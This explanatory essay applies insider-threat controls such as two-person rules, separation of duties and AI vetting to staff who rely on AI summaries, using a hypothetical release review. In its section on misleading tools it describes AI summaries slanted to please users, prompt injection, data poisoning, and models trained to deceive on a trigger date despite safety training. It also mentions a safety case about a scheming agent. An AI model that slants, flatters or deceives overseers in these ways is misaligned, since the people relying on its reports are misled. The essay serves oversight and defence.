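# What insider-threat programs teach about checking people who decide with AI help

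## Trusted people, the checks on them, and advice from AI

Organisations that hold nuclear material, large sums of money or state secrets have to give some of their staff access to them. Governments, banks and nuclear operators have long kept controls on these trusted people, mainly to stop theft, spying and sabotage. Many of the same people now take advice from AI tools, which summarise documents, analyse data and recommend decisions. If that advice is wrong, a trusted person can do serious harm even while being loyal, careful and within the rules. It is unclear how far the older controls protect against this.

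### The people and the controls

An insider is anyone an organisation trusts with access who could harm it through that access, on purpose or not. *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes employees, contractors, vendors, and custodians or repair people who hold a badge. The term therefore covers both a caretaker with a key to every room in an office building and a finance director.

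An insider-threat program is how an organisation vets and monitors its own people, and reports on and responds to the risks they pose. Schools do something similar on a small scale when they check a teacher's record before hiring, tell staff where to take a worry about a colleague, and set a procedure for suspending someone during an investigation. The US government's version is far more elaborate. An executive order signed by President Obama requires every executive-branch agency with access to classified information to run such a program, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains the twenty-six minimum standards each program must meet. The standards fall under six headings: a senior official in charge, program staff, employee training, access to information from across the agency, monitoring of activity on computer networks, and a function that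 combines the information, analyses it and responds. The first five largely support the last, which analyses behavioural anomalies, meaning signs that somebody is acting out of pattern.

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to take part in an act, each able to notice if the other does it wrongly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary definition of *two-person control* covers "incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so the rule applies to mistakes as well as crimes. A bank vault that opens only when two managers act together is one example of the rule. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how this safeguard failed at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and left with £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers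 as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.) The rule protects against one bad or mistaken person, but it gives much less protection when the same pressure reaches both people. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person can authorise, carry out and record the same transaction. In a small office, one employee orders the laptops, another pays the invoice and a third checks the bank statement. Unlike a two-person rule, which has both people attend to the same act, separation of duties gives each person a different part of the work, so a fraud at one stage should leave a mismatch for somebody at another stage to find.

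The last basic term, automation bias, comes from the study of people and machines. It is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not mention. For example, a writer may accept a spell-checker's "correction" of an unusual surname, then overlook "form" typed for "from" because no red line appears under it. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) suggest that users are more likely to over-trust a language model that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable. They add that most commercial models present their answers with equal confidence, even when uncertain, so users have few cues about which answers to check more carefully.

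### A release decision

A hypothetical reviewer at an AI company decides whether each new model may go out to customers. Before each release, the company runs a long series of tests on the model, and the results run to thousands of pages. The reviewer relies on a summary that an AI tool writes from them. This time the model has failed one test, which measures whether it will help someone break into a computer network. The failure appears in a single line near the end of the summary, among the minor issues. The reviewer reads the summary, sees no reason to hold the release, and approves it. Company policy requires a second signature, so a manager reads the same summary, reaches the same conclusion, and signs too.

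On paper, the controls have all worked, and an auditor who went through the file would find nothing missing. Two people took part, both with the proper authority and neither with a corrupt motive. The duties were also separated, since one team ran the tests, the reviewer authorised the release and a third group will carry it out.

Both signatories received the same account of the evidence, but the file does not show this. That paragraph of text could have influenced both decisions without anyone intending it to, whereas the common cause at the Northern Bank was a kidnapping.

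### Whether an insider has to mean harm

Whether the reviewer counts as an insider threat depends on the definition. The reviewer does not count under *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear facilities. The guide defines an insider as an "adversary" with authorised access, and an adversary as anyone who performs or attempts a malicious act, so a clerk who makes an honest mistake is not an insider. A clerk who acts because criminals are holding his family does count, because the guide lists coercion among the motives.

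The IAEA widened its terms in 2020. Its revised *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* reserves "insider adversary" for people who act with awareness, intent and motivation. It adds the "unwitting insider", who has no such intent and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them. The guide's example is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that appears to come from a trusted source. That definition would cover the reviewer if somebody had tampered with the summarising tool, but not if the tool had merely made a mistake, because it still requires an adversary. Much of the guide's preventive advice also still concerns motive. It tells operators to look, before and after they grant access, for "undesirable behaviours or characteristics that may indicate motivation", but the reviewer has no such motivation.

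US guidance does not require an insider threat to be malicious. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) includes "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts." In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) find the same breadth in US definitions going back to 2012. They conclude that harm can count even when the insider believes the action is righteous or harmless, a description that fits the reviewer well.

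The worked examples fit less well. CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, and accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. The reviewer ignored no rule and, unlike the sender of that email, did what they meant to do when they approved the release. Their mistake was in what they believed about the test results. CISA's closest example is the employee who falls for a phishing email, and there too somebody set out to deceive.

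Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who "betrays trust" by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which sounds like disloyalty. But they also treat intention as a matter of degree, from deliberate to unwitting, and they separately rate how far an outside party manipulates or directs the insider. Those scales cover an honest person under heavy outside influence, even if "betrayal" is an odd word for what that person does.

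A program could include unwitting harm and still miss the release decision. A narrower American definition, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2015), covers people who act "wittingly, or unwittingly", but only if they break law or policy in a way that causes or risks harm, or commit destructive acts. The reviewer followed policy exactly, so the definition doesn't cover the decision unless the release itself counts as destructive.

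CISA revised its main insider-threat guide in September 2026 and added material on AI, but news reports differ on what that material covers. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), it covers only AI that people use to manipulate or deceive employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes it similarly. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a broader list, which includes insiders who poison a model's training data or alter its parameters, and employees who expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems. These cases involve deception, tampering or leakage, so they don't include an honest employee who acts on an AI tool's mistaken summary, unless an insider has tampered with the tool.

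### Three ways a tool can mislead an honest user

A random error, an accidental slant or a planted slant could have made the summary play down the failed test. The reviewer would see the same words in each case, but the company would need different checks. Personnel security already distinguishes among people in this way. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's online archive, suggests better training or procedures against honest mistakes, and better engagement of workers against negligence.

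Random errors tend not to repeat. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", which Martin and Mercer describe as confidently producing plausible statements that are exaggerated or wrong, and they can also misread a row in a table. Suppose the tool plays down any given failure in one summary out of twenty, purely by chance. If the first summary does so, a second one, generated afresh, would contradict it nineteen times out of twenty, and the disagreement would prompt somebody to recheck the results. That figure is optimistic, since a badly laid-out table may cause the same error on both runs. Even so, generating a second summary takes little effort, and the company in the example loses this check by giving the manager the reviewer's copy.

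A slant is a consistent lean in a tool's output towards one kind of conclusion, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Martin and Mercer note that training models to be helpful also tends to make them too eager to keep the customer happy, so a reviewer whose question shows they hope to release on time may get a reassuring answer. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying a system's standing instructions until its behaviour changes. An instruction to keep summaries short and constructive might push bad news towards the bottom.

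Running the tool twice can do harm if the tool has a slant. If it plays down failures nineteen times out of twenty, the second summary will nearly always agree with the first, and the agreement will look like confirmation. A slant is also hard to identify from a single case, because a reasonable person might call one failed test minor. It becomes visible when somebody compares many summaries with the original results and finds that they always err toward playing down failures. The company could also run a seeded test by adding a known failure to the results and checking whether it reaches the summary and whether the reviewer notices.

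A planted slant comes from someone tampering with the tool. Poisoning its data and altering its parameters, both on Security Today's list, are two ways to do this. Martin and Mercer describe a third, in which an outsider or a malicious employee injects instructions into the prompts that the system reads. Whoever plants the slant can choose when it appears. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date, and some deception survived later attempts to train it out. A tool like that could summarise every seeded failure accurately and mislead the reviewer only about the one model that mattered to the person who altered it. Its past accuracy would then help the deception by giving the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

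So the company also needs to control who can change the tool and record every change. It could have a model from a different vendor summarise the same results, much as Martin and Mercer propose that models from several vendors check one another's output. If someone planted the slant, there may also be a disloyal employee for an ordinary insider-threat program to find. That employee maintains the software or supplies its data and never signs a release form, so a program that watches only the reviewer and the manager, who are both innocent, would miss the person responsible.

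In all three cases, a person could catch the problem by reading the failed test in the original results. That takes the hours the summary is meant to save, and no company will do it for every test for every release. The company has to choose which results to check, usually without knowing which kind of fault it faces.

There are three broad views on what the company should do. One is that existing controls carry over, because they check what a person does, largely regardless of motive. Another is that the company should manage the AI tool as an insider, with its own vetting and monitoring. The third is that the reviewer's mistake is ordinary human error, which security programs are poorly placed to deal with. The views differ on whether a check designed to catch disloyalty also catches a sincere but misdirected judgement.

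## The view that existing controls carry over because they check actions

The argument for relying on existing controls starts from the fact that most of them check what trusted people do, and only a few, such as background checks, look at why. If a reviewer approves an AI model that failed a test, the approval is equally wrong whether a competitor bribed the reviewer, the reviewer was exhausted, or an AI summary played down the failure. A colleague who compares the approval with the test results will find the same mismatch in each case and can stop the release without knowing the cause.

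Checking actions is an advantage because the cause of a bad decision is often hard to find. A person who has absorbed a slant from an AI tool can't report it, and their colleagues see only somebody doing the job conscientiously. A misled person is also easier to catch than a corrupt one in one respect, because they don't hide evidence, such as a failed test that a corrupt reviewer might delete from the file.

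But requiring a second person gives less protection against someone who sincerely believes the act is right. Having to act in front of a witness or recruit an accomplice deters a thief, but not a sincere person, who may well persuade the witness that the act is right. The control then depends entirely on the second person noticing the mistake. US rules for handling nuclear weapons set out in detail what the second person needs to do that.

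### How the two-person concept works

The "two-person concept" is the two-person rule as American nuclear forces apply it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (Instruction 91-104, 2013), it aims to prevent anyone working alone from carrying out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. This aim covers good-faith mistakes, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable.

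Each unit first identifies "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, and limits entry to people who qualify. Staff who control the entrance can't count as the second person for someone working inside. If a job needs a specialist who doesn't qualify, a qualified pair must escort them and should be able to recognise a mistake in the specialist's work.

Each team member must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people for nuclear duties, and must have completed nuclear safety training. Each must also know the task's safety requirements, be assigned to perform it, and be able to "promptly detect" a wrong step. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team.

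Once work begins, the team must follow the rule until authorised staff relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act immediately to prevent or stop it, and must report deviations to a supervisor. The U.S. Air Force also requires a report when a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with or damage something, even if they touched nothing. A momentary lapse that gave nobody such an opportunity is not a violation.

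A broader instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2020) has since replaced this one. It keeps nearly all of the procedure but has a more cautiously stated aim, to "minimize and detect opportunities" for someone acting alone to do something wrong.

The US Department of Energy, whose contractors assemble and dismantle the weapons, has its own version. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009), each member of a team must have:

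- certification in the Human Reliability Program, which screens people for reliability and for physical and mental suitability;
- authorised access to the area;
- technical knowledge of the task;
- knowledge of the safety and security requirements that apply to it;
- a position from which to detect incorrect or unauthorised acts and take appropriate action.

The department cancelled the manual in 2015, but the order now in force, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), keeps the same five conditions. It also keeps a stricter form of the concept, "person-to-person coverage", for stages that are especially vulnerable to accidents or deliberate acts, such as when the main conventional explosive is exposed. Nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. Both team members watch every operation, and both are responsible for its safety. Somebody reads each step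 of the written procedure aloud, then a worker performs it, and then the team documents its completion. If the two can't step back from the weapon during the reading, a third person has to read.

The two people therefore watch each other, and both compare the work with a text that the weapon's designers reviewed beforehand.

### The release decision under the same conditions

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example, whose reviewer and manager both overlooked a failed computer-intrusion test, adopted the Energy Department's five conditions for its second signature.

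Reliability certification would change nothing, because both people are honest and fit for the job, and closer screening would only confirm that. Both also have authorised access in that they may sign the form, but the access that matters here is to the original test results. If the testing team doesn't share those, the manager can check only the summary.

The manager might not meet the condition on technical knowledge. Someone who runs the product schedule may be able to follow a summary but not interpret the results behind it. The company would then need a second person who understands how the intrusion test works and what a failing score looks like.

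Knowing the company's rules helps only if they are definite. A second person who knows the policy well can apply it if it holds back any model that fails the intrusion test, but has very little to apply if signatories are only asked to "consider the results."

The company most clearly fails the last condition. The manager had the authority to refuse but was poorly placed to detect the mistake, because they saw only an account that played it down. The Energy Department wouldn't accept it as two-person coverage if the second technician in a weapons plant signed after reading a description of the work and never looked at the weapon.

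People who favour the existing controls can therefore argue that this company never really applied the two-person rule, so the rule did not fail. The company collected two signatures, but the second added little independence because both people had relied on the same tool. A manager who opened the intrusion test results would probably have caught the error.

This is persuasive, but applying the control properly takes a lot of work. Nuclear operators accept that work and have two people stand beside a weapon while somebody reads out each step. The AI company bought its summarising tool to avoid that kind of effort. It could adopt the Energy Department's compromise, which keeps the strictest coverage for the most dangerous stages, and have the manager read the original results only for tests that could stop a release.

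The 2009 manual also has a software rule that applies here with little change. Some computer-controlled test equipment connects to a weapon's electrical circuits. The U.S. Department of Energy did not allow operators to rely on software to assure that the weapon was in a safe state. If they used software to reach that state, they had to verify it by separate means. A company with a similar rule could still use an AI summary to decide what to read first, but could not treat the summary as proof that the model had passed.

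### Separation of duties

Separation of duties covers authorising, carrying out and recording a transaction, and also reconciling, which means comparing the record with what it describes, such as the stock in a warehouse. Separation of duties is still standard practice. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, has a section on it under the design of control activities.

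David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to computer systems in their influential 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time focused on keeping information secret. Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about whether their information is correct. *Commercial Security*, a page on the website of Cambridge University's computer science department, explains the point with stock lists and ledgers. Both record physical things, so staff can count the stock or the money and check it against the data in the computer.

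Their model combines two mechanisms. The first, the "well-formed transaction", lets users change important data only through approved programs that keep it internally consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping makes a clerk enter each payment in two places that must balance. The second, separation of duty, helps keep the data consistent with the world outside the computer.

Clark and Wilson illustrated this with a purchase. Different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. If one person did all four jobs, they could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never came, and the books would still balance. Only a stock count would reveal the fraud. The same count would also reveal the shortfall if an honest clerk wrongly believed that the goods had arrived.

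The model also covers information that enters from outside the controlled system, such as whatever a user types at a keyboard. Clark and Wilson called this an "unconstrained data item" and required an approved program either to turn it into valid data or to reject it. An AI tool's summary fits this description, but at the AI company the summary went straight into the release decision without such a step. A program can easily reject an impossible date or an unknown account number, but no simple program can establish that several paragraphs of prose fairly describe the evidence.

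A small company without enough people to fill all these roles permanently can use "dynamic" separation, which applies to each transaction rather than each job title. One engineer could test the first model and check the paperwork for the second, while a colleague did the reverse. Nash and Poland, who examined how Clark and Wilson's ideas worked in practice, concluded that businesses could implement a dynamic policy efficiently. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that included separation of duty but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's formal rules, so a company can separate duties without adopting the whole Clark-Wilson model.

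### What Barings failed to separate

The collapse of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, in February 1995 is a standard example of what can happen when duties aren't separated. Nick Leeson had joined the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades, as Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

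Barings had authorised Leeson to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which its managers regarded as low-risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that he instead made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds, altered the details of his transactions, and put the losses in secret accounts. The losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million two months later. Closing his remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, while the group's recorded capital had been about £350 million.

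Leeson's control of the records was only part of the problem. His managers in London sent Singapore the money that covered the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trading positions. Most seem to have believed that the bank was lending the money to clients. Nobody asked why these supposed loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Clarke said that managers who examined the information behind the requests should have discovered that it was meaningless.

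In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop running the back office, but the bank did not act. Inspectors in Singapore later concluded that the group could probably have averted collapse by acting at any point until February 1995. According to their report, as quoted in The Independent, the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the eventual total.

The London managers are a better match for the misled reviewer than Leeson, who deceived his employer on purpose. They approved payments they thought were funding ordinary business because a source they trusted had given them false information. Reconciliation would have protected them without anyone needing to know what Leeson was thinking. The official inquiry identified the missing controls even though it could not determine his motives, or even whether he had acted alone.

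The same four duties can be set out for the release review.

| Duty | Barings | The release review |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | London managers approve funds without an independent check | The reviewer and the manager approve the release |
| Carrying out | Leeson trades | A separate group releases the model |
| Recording | Leeson's back office processes the trades | The testing team records the results, and an AI tool summarises them |
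| Reconciling | Nobody matches the funds to trading positions | Nobody compares the summary with the results |

The AI company separates the first three duties much better than Barings did, but it has the same gap in the last row. A clerk or a short conventional program could fill that gap without another senior signatory, by listing every failed test in the original results and confirming that each one appears prominently on the release form. This check would catch a random error in the summary or an accidental slant that buried failures. It would also catch a planted slant, provided that whoever tampered with the tool could not also alter the results or the list. For this kind of mistake, the view that existing controls carry over looks right.

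### Acts with an outside standard and open judgements

All of these checks need a standard that is independent of the person deciding and that someone else can use to see whether the act is correct. The nuclear technicians have a written procedure, the clerk has the goods on the shelf, and the London managers could have asked for Leeson's actual trading positions. Many important decisions have no such standard. They are open judgements, on which two competent people can look at the same evidence and disagree without either having made a demonstrable mistake.

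A code is about as clear as an outside standard can be. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes systems that need specific coded inputs before anyone can launch an intercontinental missile or arm certain bombs. A wrong code doesn't work, even if the person entering it sincerely believes it is right.

A dose of medicine has a standard too, since a nurse can compare the syringe with the prescription, but someone has to make the comparison. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study of how safely hospital staff give opioids, found that staff often didn't. Although 95% of participants drew up the correct volume, they performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. The most common item was the dosage check, which 48% performed.

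It is also unclear how much double-checking helps in real hospitals. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication administration errors than a single check. Most of the comparative studies had not defined or examined whether staff checked independently, so the result could reflect poor checking rather than a useless control. Either way, an outside standard makes it possible to catch an error but does not guarantee that the checker will catch it.

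Checking an action against a standard can also leave the more important question unanswered. The nurse can confirm that the syringe matches the prescription, but would also approve a correctly measured dose of a drug that the doctor should not have prescribed. Nuclear codes have the same limit. They help to show that an order is authentic, but not that it is wise. The U.S. Department of Defense aims to prevent deliberate launches except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority", and for safety design the U.S. Air Force treats targeting data from national command channels as "valid upon receipt". There are good reasons not to have missile crews debate strategy. But if a leader gave a disastrous order because of bad advice, from an AI tool or anyone else, two crew members who checked each other's every step would still carry it out.

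The Barings affair also included an open judgement. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an "informal concession" from this requirement. The inquiry later called that an error of judgement, and criticised the Bank for taking almost two years to reimpose the limit. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition in a debate recorded in Hansard, quoted the report's finding that the Bank appeared to have no guideline or system for deciding the matter. A second official could have countersigned the concession, but would have had little to check it against except a personal opinion of Barings. The inquiry could not determine whether the Bank's delay had contributed to the collapse.

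The AI company's release decision has parts of both kinds. If the company set a pass mark in advance, whether the model failed the intrusion test is a matter of fact, but whether the failure should stop the release may not be. Suppose the AI tool had accurately reported the failure at the top of its summary, followed by an argument that the test was unrealistic and that existing safeguards made the risk small, and the reviewer had found this convincing and approved the release. The manager would open the original results, as the nuclear conditions require, and find that every fact in the summary was correct. The clerk would confirm that the failure was on the form.

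If that argument is slanted, perhaps because it leaves out a good reason to doubt the safeguards, none of these checks will reveal it. A well-informed second opinion from the manager is still worth having, but it wouldn't settle whether the reviewer was right, since the manager might be wrong to disagree or might agree only because the same argument persuaded them.

The best reply is to replace as many judgements as possible with rules set before anyone knows the results. The company could decide in January to hold any release that fails an intrusion test, so that a persuasive summary in June would have less influence on the decision. Somebody still has to choose the rule, possibly with an AI tool's help, and it won't cover a type of failure that nobody foresaw. But people usually choose rules more carefully when no particular product's release depends on the choice.

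Exceptions are a harder problem. The Bank of England waived the 25% requirement, which was a standard of this sort. A company under pressure to ship will also find reasons why its rule shouldn't apply, and an AI tool can quickly supply good-sounding ones. The U.S. Air Force's 2013 instruction allowed departures from the two-person concept only with specific permission in a weapon system's safety rules or in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the weapon. It added that war-plan exercises did not count as emergencies. The AI company could write a similarly short list and send any other request to somebody who has examined the original results and has not read the summary. That person would still be making a judgement that the rules don't settle, and a second signature could not show whether it was correct.

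## The view that the AI tool should be managed as an insider

Supporters of this view want organisations to vet and monitor an AI tool much as they would a new employee. If a second signature cannot show whether a judgement was correct, the AI company could instead test the tool that shaped it, using many cases where the company already knows the answer.

### Personnel security applied to AI

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer make the most detailed case for this view. Martin used to run the British government body that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that their definition of an insider as a person who betrays trust works equally well if "person" is replaced with "entity".

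They describe human insiders by five main variables and apply each to AI:

- Intentionality is how far the insider means to do something harmful. For a language model, they equate intent with the system's design and instructions, though harmful behaviour can also emerge that nobody designed or asked for.
- External influence is how far an outside party, such as a hostile state, directs the person or the AI system.
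- Covertness is how well the insider hides. AI may be harder to catch than a person, partly because people find its behaviour strange and hard to interpret.
- Timing is whether the tendency to do harm arose before or after the insider joined. Most known human insiders turned after joining. An AI system may have the tendency when a company buys it, or acquire it later through new data, edited instructions or tampering.
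- Access is what the insider can legitimately reach. AI systems tend to have a lot of it, because companies buy them to process large volumes of information.

The protective measures fall into three groups. "Pre-trust" measures, such as vetting, come before the organisation grants access. "In-trust" measures, such as monitoring, continue afterwards. "Foundations", such as governance and workplace culture, support the other two groups.

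Before trusting an AI system, an organisation could read its model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test scores, much as it would read a job applicant's CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, similar to criminal records for people. Once the system is in use, staff could report concerns about it confidentially, as they can about a colleague, and software could monitor it for unusual behaviour.

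### An honest employee and a slanted tool

Martin and Mercer write mainly about AI systems that do harm themselves. Their scheme can also cover the release reviewer who follows a slanted summary, if the company applies it to both the reviewer and the tool. The reviewer is then the unwitting insider, and the tool is the external influence. This stretches the term "external influence", which refers to an outside adversary, because an accidental slant has no adversary behind it.

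| Variable | The reviewer | The summarising tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Means to approve only safe models | Needs no intent, since training or instructions can favour reassuring answers |
| External influence | Depends on the tool for an account of the evidence | None if the slant is accidental; whoever tampered with the tool if it is planted |
| Covertness | Hides nothing | Each summary looks reasonable, and the slant shows only across many |
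| Timing | Became a risk on starting to rely on the tool | May have had the slant at purchase or gained it in an update |
| Access | Can approve a release | Can approve nothing, but influences everyone who reads its summaries |

Because the reviewer is honest, the company has to vet and monitor mainly the tool. It should also know how heavily the reviewer relies on the tool and whether they ever open the original results.

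The tool's access is easy to underestimate. A program that can read one folder and change nothing looks harmless on a list of permissions, even if the company's most important decisions depend on what it writes.

### What the measures would involve

Before adopting the tool, the company would test it for slant on its intended work. High reading comprehension scores on a model card are little guide to how the tool will treat a failed intrusion test on page 900. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the specific circumstances where an agency will use them, though they are mainly concerned with leaks and sabotage. The AI company could give the tool results from past releases, where the company already knows which failures mattered, and compare the tool's summaries with those results.

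The direction of the tool's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the tool misjudges the importance of ten findings, and had as many chances to exaggerate problems as to understate them. If the errors were random, nine or more would be understatements in only about one in a hundred such tests, so that result would be good evidence that the tool tends to understate problems.

The test also needs enough cases. A tool that randomly hides one failure in twenty has a 36% chance of handling twenty test failures perfectly. The company would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Fortunately, as Martin and Mercer point out, language models are "endlessly patient", and automated tests run quickly.

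Even when a judgement has no agreed right answer, the company can test the tool by changing a detail that should make no difference. It could submit the same results twice, once with a note that the launch is already late, and see whether the recommendation changes. It could also ask about an identical failure in its own model and in a competitor's. If the tool repeatedly judges one more leniently than the other, it is biased, even if nobody can say which verdict is right. A second signatory checking decisions one at a time could not make this comparison, because they would see only one of the two answers.

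The company would then repeat the tests after every update. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks may develop if an organisation examines an upgrade less closely than the original. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want agencies to validate a model's reliability continuously, not just when they acquire it. An update might be a new version of the model, a change to its standing instructions or a new set of documents for it to draw on. The vendor controls some of these, so the company would need a contract that requires advance notice and lets it keep the old version until it has finished testing.

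Limiting which decisions the tool may inform corresponds to limiting an employee's access. The company might let the tool summarise routine tests and suggest what to read first, but bar it from advising on whether a failed safety test should stop a release. Such limits tend to weaken over time. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees accumulate access as they change jobs because nobody cancels their old rights. An advisory tool can gain influence even if its permissions stay the same. A team might buy it to summarise meetings, find it useful, and a year later ask it to draft release recommendations. The company therefore has to compare the list of permitted uses with how staff actually use the tool.

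Staff also need a channel for reporting odd advice. A reviewer who sees one summary list a failure among the minor issues may not think it worth mentioning, but if six reviewers report similar summaries, whoever collects the reports can see a pattern. Each report should include the summary, the user's question and the source documents, so somebody can rerun the task. Confidentiality would help, because reporting bad advice may mean admitting to following it. The channel will still miss advice so persuasively slanted that nobody finds it odd.

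The most useful of the foundations is probably a named owner with the authority to withdraw the tool. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can be held meaningfully accountable, and that nobody has agreed on who should be accountable instead. Before something goes wrong, a company can at least decide internally who that will be.

### How far industry has taken up the idea

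The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published the essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. His seven principles include tamper-proof records of what models do, continuous testing that covers system changes, and the ability to stop a model mid-task.

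*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI both responded to the essay. Nadella made the point again in a recorded conversation for a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. He said companies need to treat "some of these models as insider risk", according to The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026).

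Nadella briefly mentions recommendations, but most of his essay is about models that act. He mainly proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." The AI company in the example had already done that, since the tool supplied a summary and two people held all the authority, but the company still released the unsafe model. An emergency brake wouldn't have helped either, because the tool had finished its task before the reviewer began reading.

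Two of his principles do apply to advice. One is that an important outcome should never depend on a single model, which a company might meet by using models from several vendors. The other is that validation must be independent of the model being checked. The company's release process broke both principles.

Surveys suggest that many security chiefs already think of AI as an insider, although the surveys' sponsors often sell products or services for managing the risk. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. At 95% of the companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system had been linked to an insider incident in the past year, but that figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

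On average, respondents to the Trellix survey attributed 43% of insider incidents to accidental or careless acts by trusted people, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. The misled reviewer fits none of these categories well. A company would probably record the release as carelessness, if it recorded an incident at all, and the statistics would not show the tool's part in it.

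Other surveys have a similar emphasis. Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026), which the security vendor produced with Cybersecurity Insiders from a survey of 725 professionals, is subtitled "The Year AI Became an Insider" and describes agents "acting like digital employees". PwC's *Insider risk* (2026), for which the consulting firm surveyed its own clients, calls AI a "risk amplifier" and reports that no respondent felt very well prepared. A Darktrace survey on the Cloud Security Alliance's website (2026) found 92% of security leaders concerned about agents and 44% "extremely or very concerned" about outside language models such as ChatGPT, but the different thresholds make the two figures hard to compare.

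*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) provides better evidence about advice. The survey, run by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, and sponsored by Backslash Security, asked 536 IT and security professionals how often an AI security tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction in the past year. About two-thirds reported at least one occasion, and 9% reported more than twenty. The true numbers are probably higher, because people could report only the occasions they noticed.

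The same survey suggests that vetting is often superficial. Although 69% of organisations assessed outside suppliers' AI, 47% of that group also trusted vendors to manage their own AI risks without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. Bromiley concludes that when an organisation does both, its assessments must amount to form-filling. He also warns that periodic reviews, which 52% of respondents used to validate their AI tools, can miss changes in the tools' behaviour between reviews.

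In a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by the publisher O'Reilly, 49% listed staff trusting unchecked AI output among their main concerns (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). When O'Reilly asked about agents, the top concern was excessive permissions or the lack of a clear owner. So the industry recognises the risk from bad AI advice, but most of its discussion of AI as an insider is about software that logs in and takes actions.

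### A safety case compared with insider-risk guidance

Engineers can study an AI system closely and still overlook its influence on staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concentrates on scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues aims the company did not intend.

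The team then compared the draft safety case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, the successor to the body that Martin once ran. Sabotage was important in both. But the safety case did not cover the possibility that the AI might have a malign influence on RobotCorp's employees or could help an outsider get into the company's systems. It also had little on motivation, which the guidance lists with capability and opportunity as precursors of harmful behaviour. The team had assumed that the agent was misaligned and relied on controls to contain it.

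The draft left human misuse of the AI to another safety case. Barrett and colleagues accept this for a research exercise, but suggest that in a real project it might mean the engineers had focused on the wrong risks. They also list an unresolved objection to the claim that every remaining risk had been identified, which is that continued use of the agent "may change employee behaviour in unforeseeable ways". They rate this objection as highly severe and think that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it.

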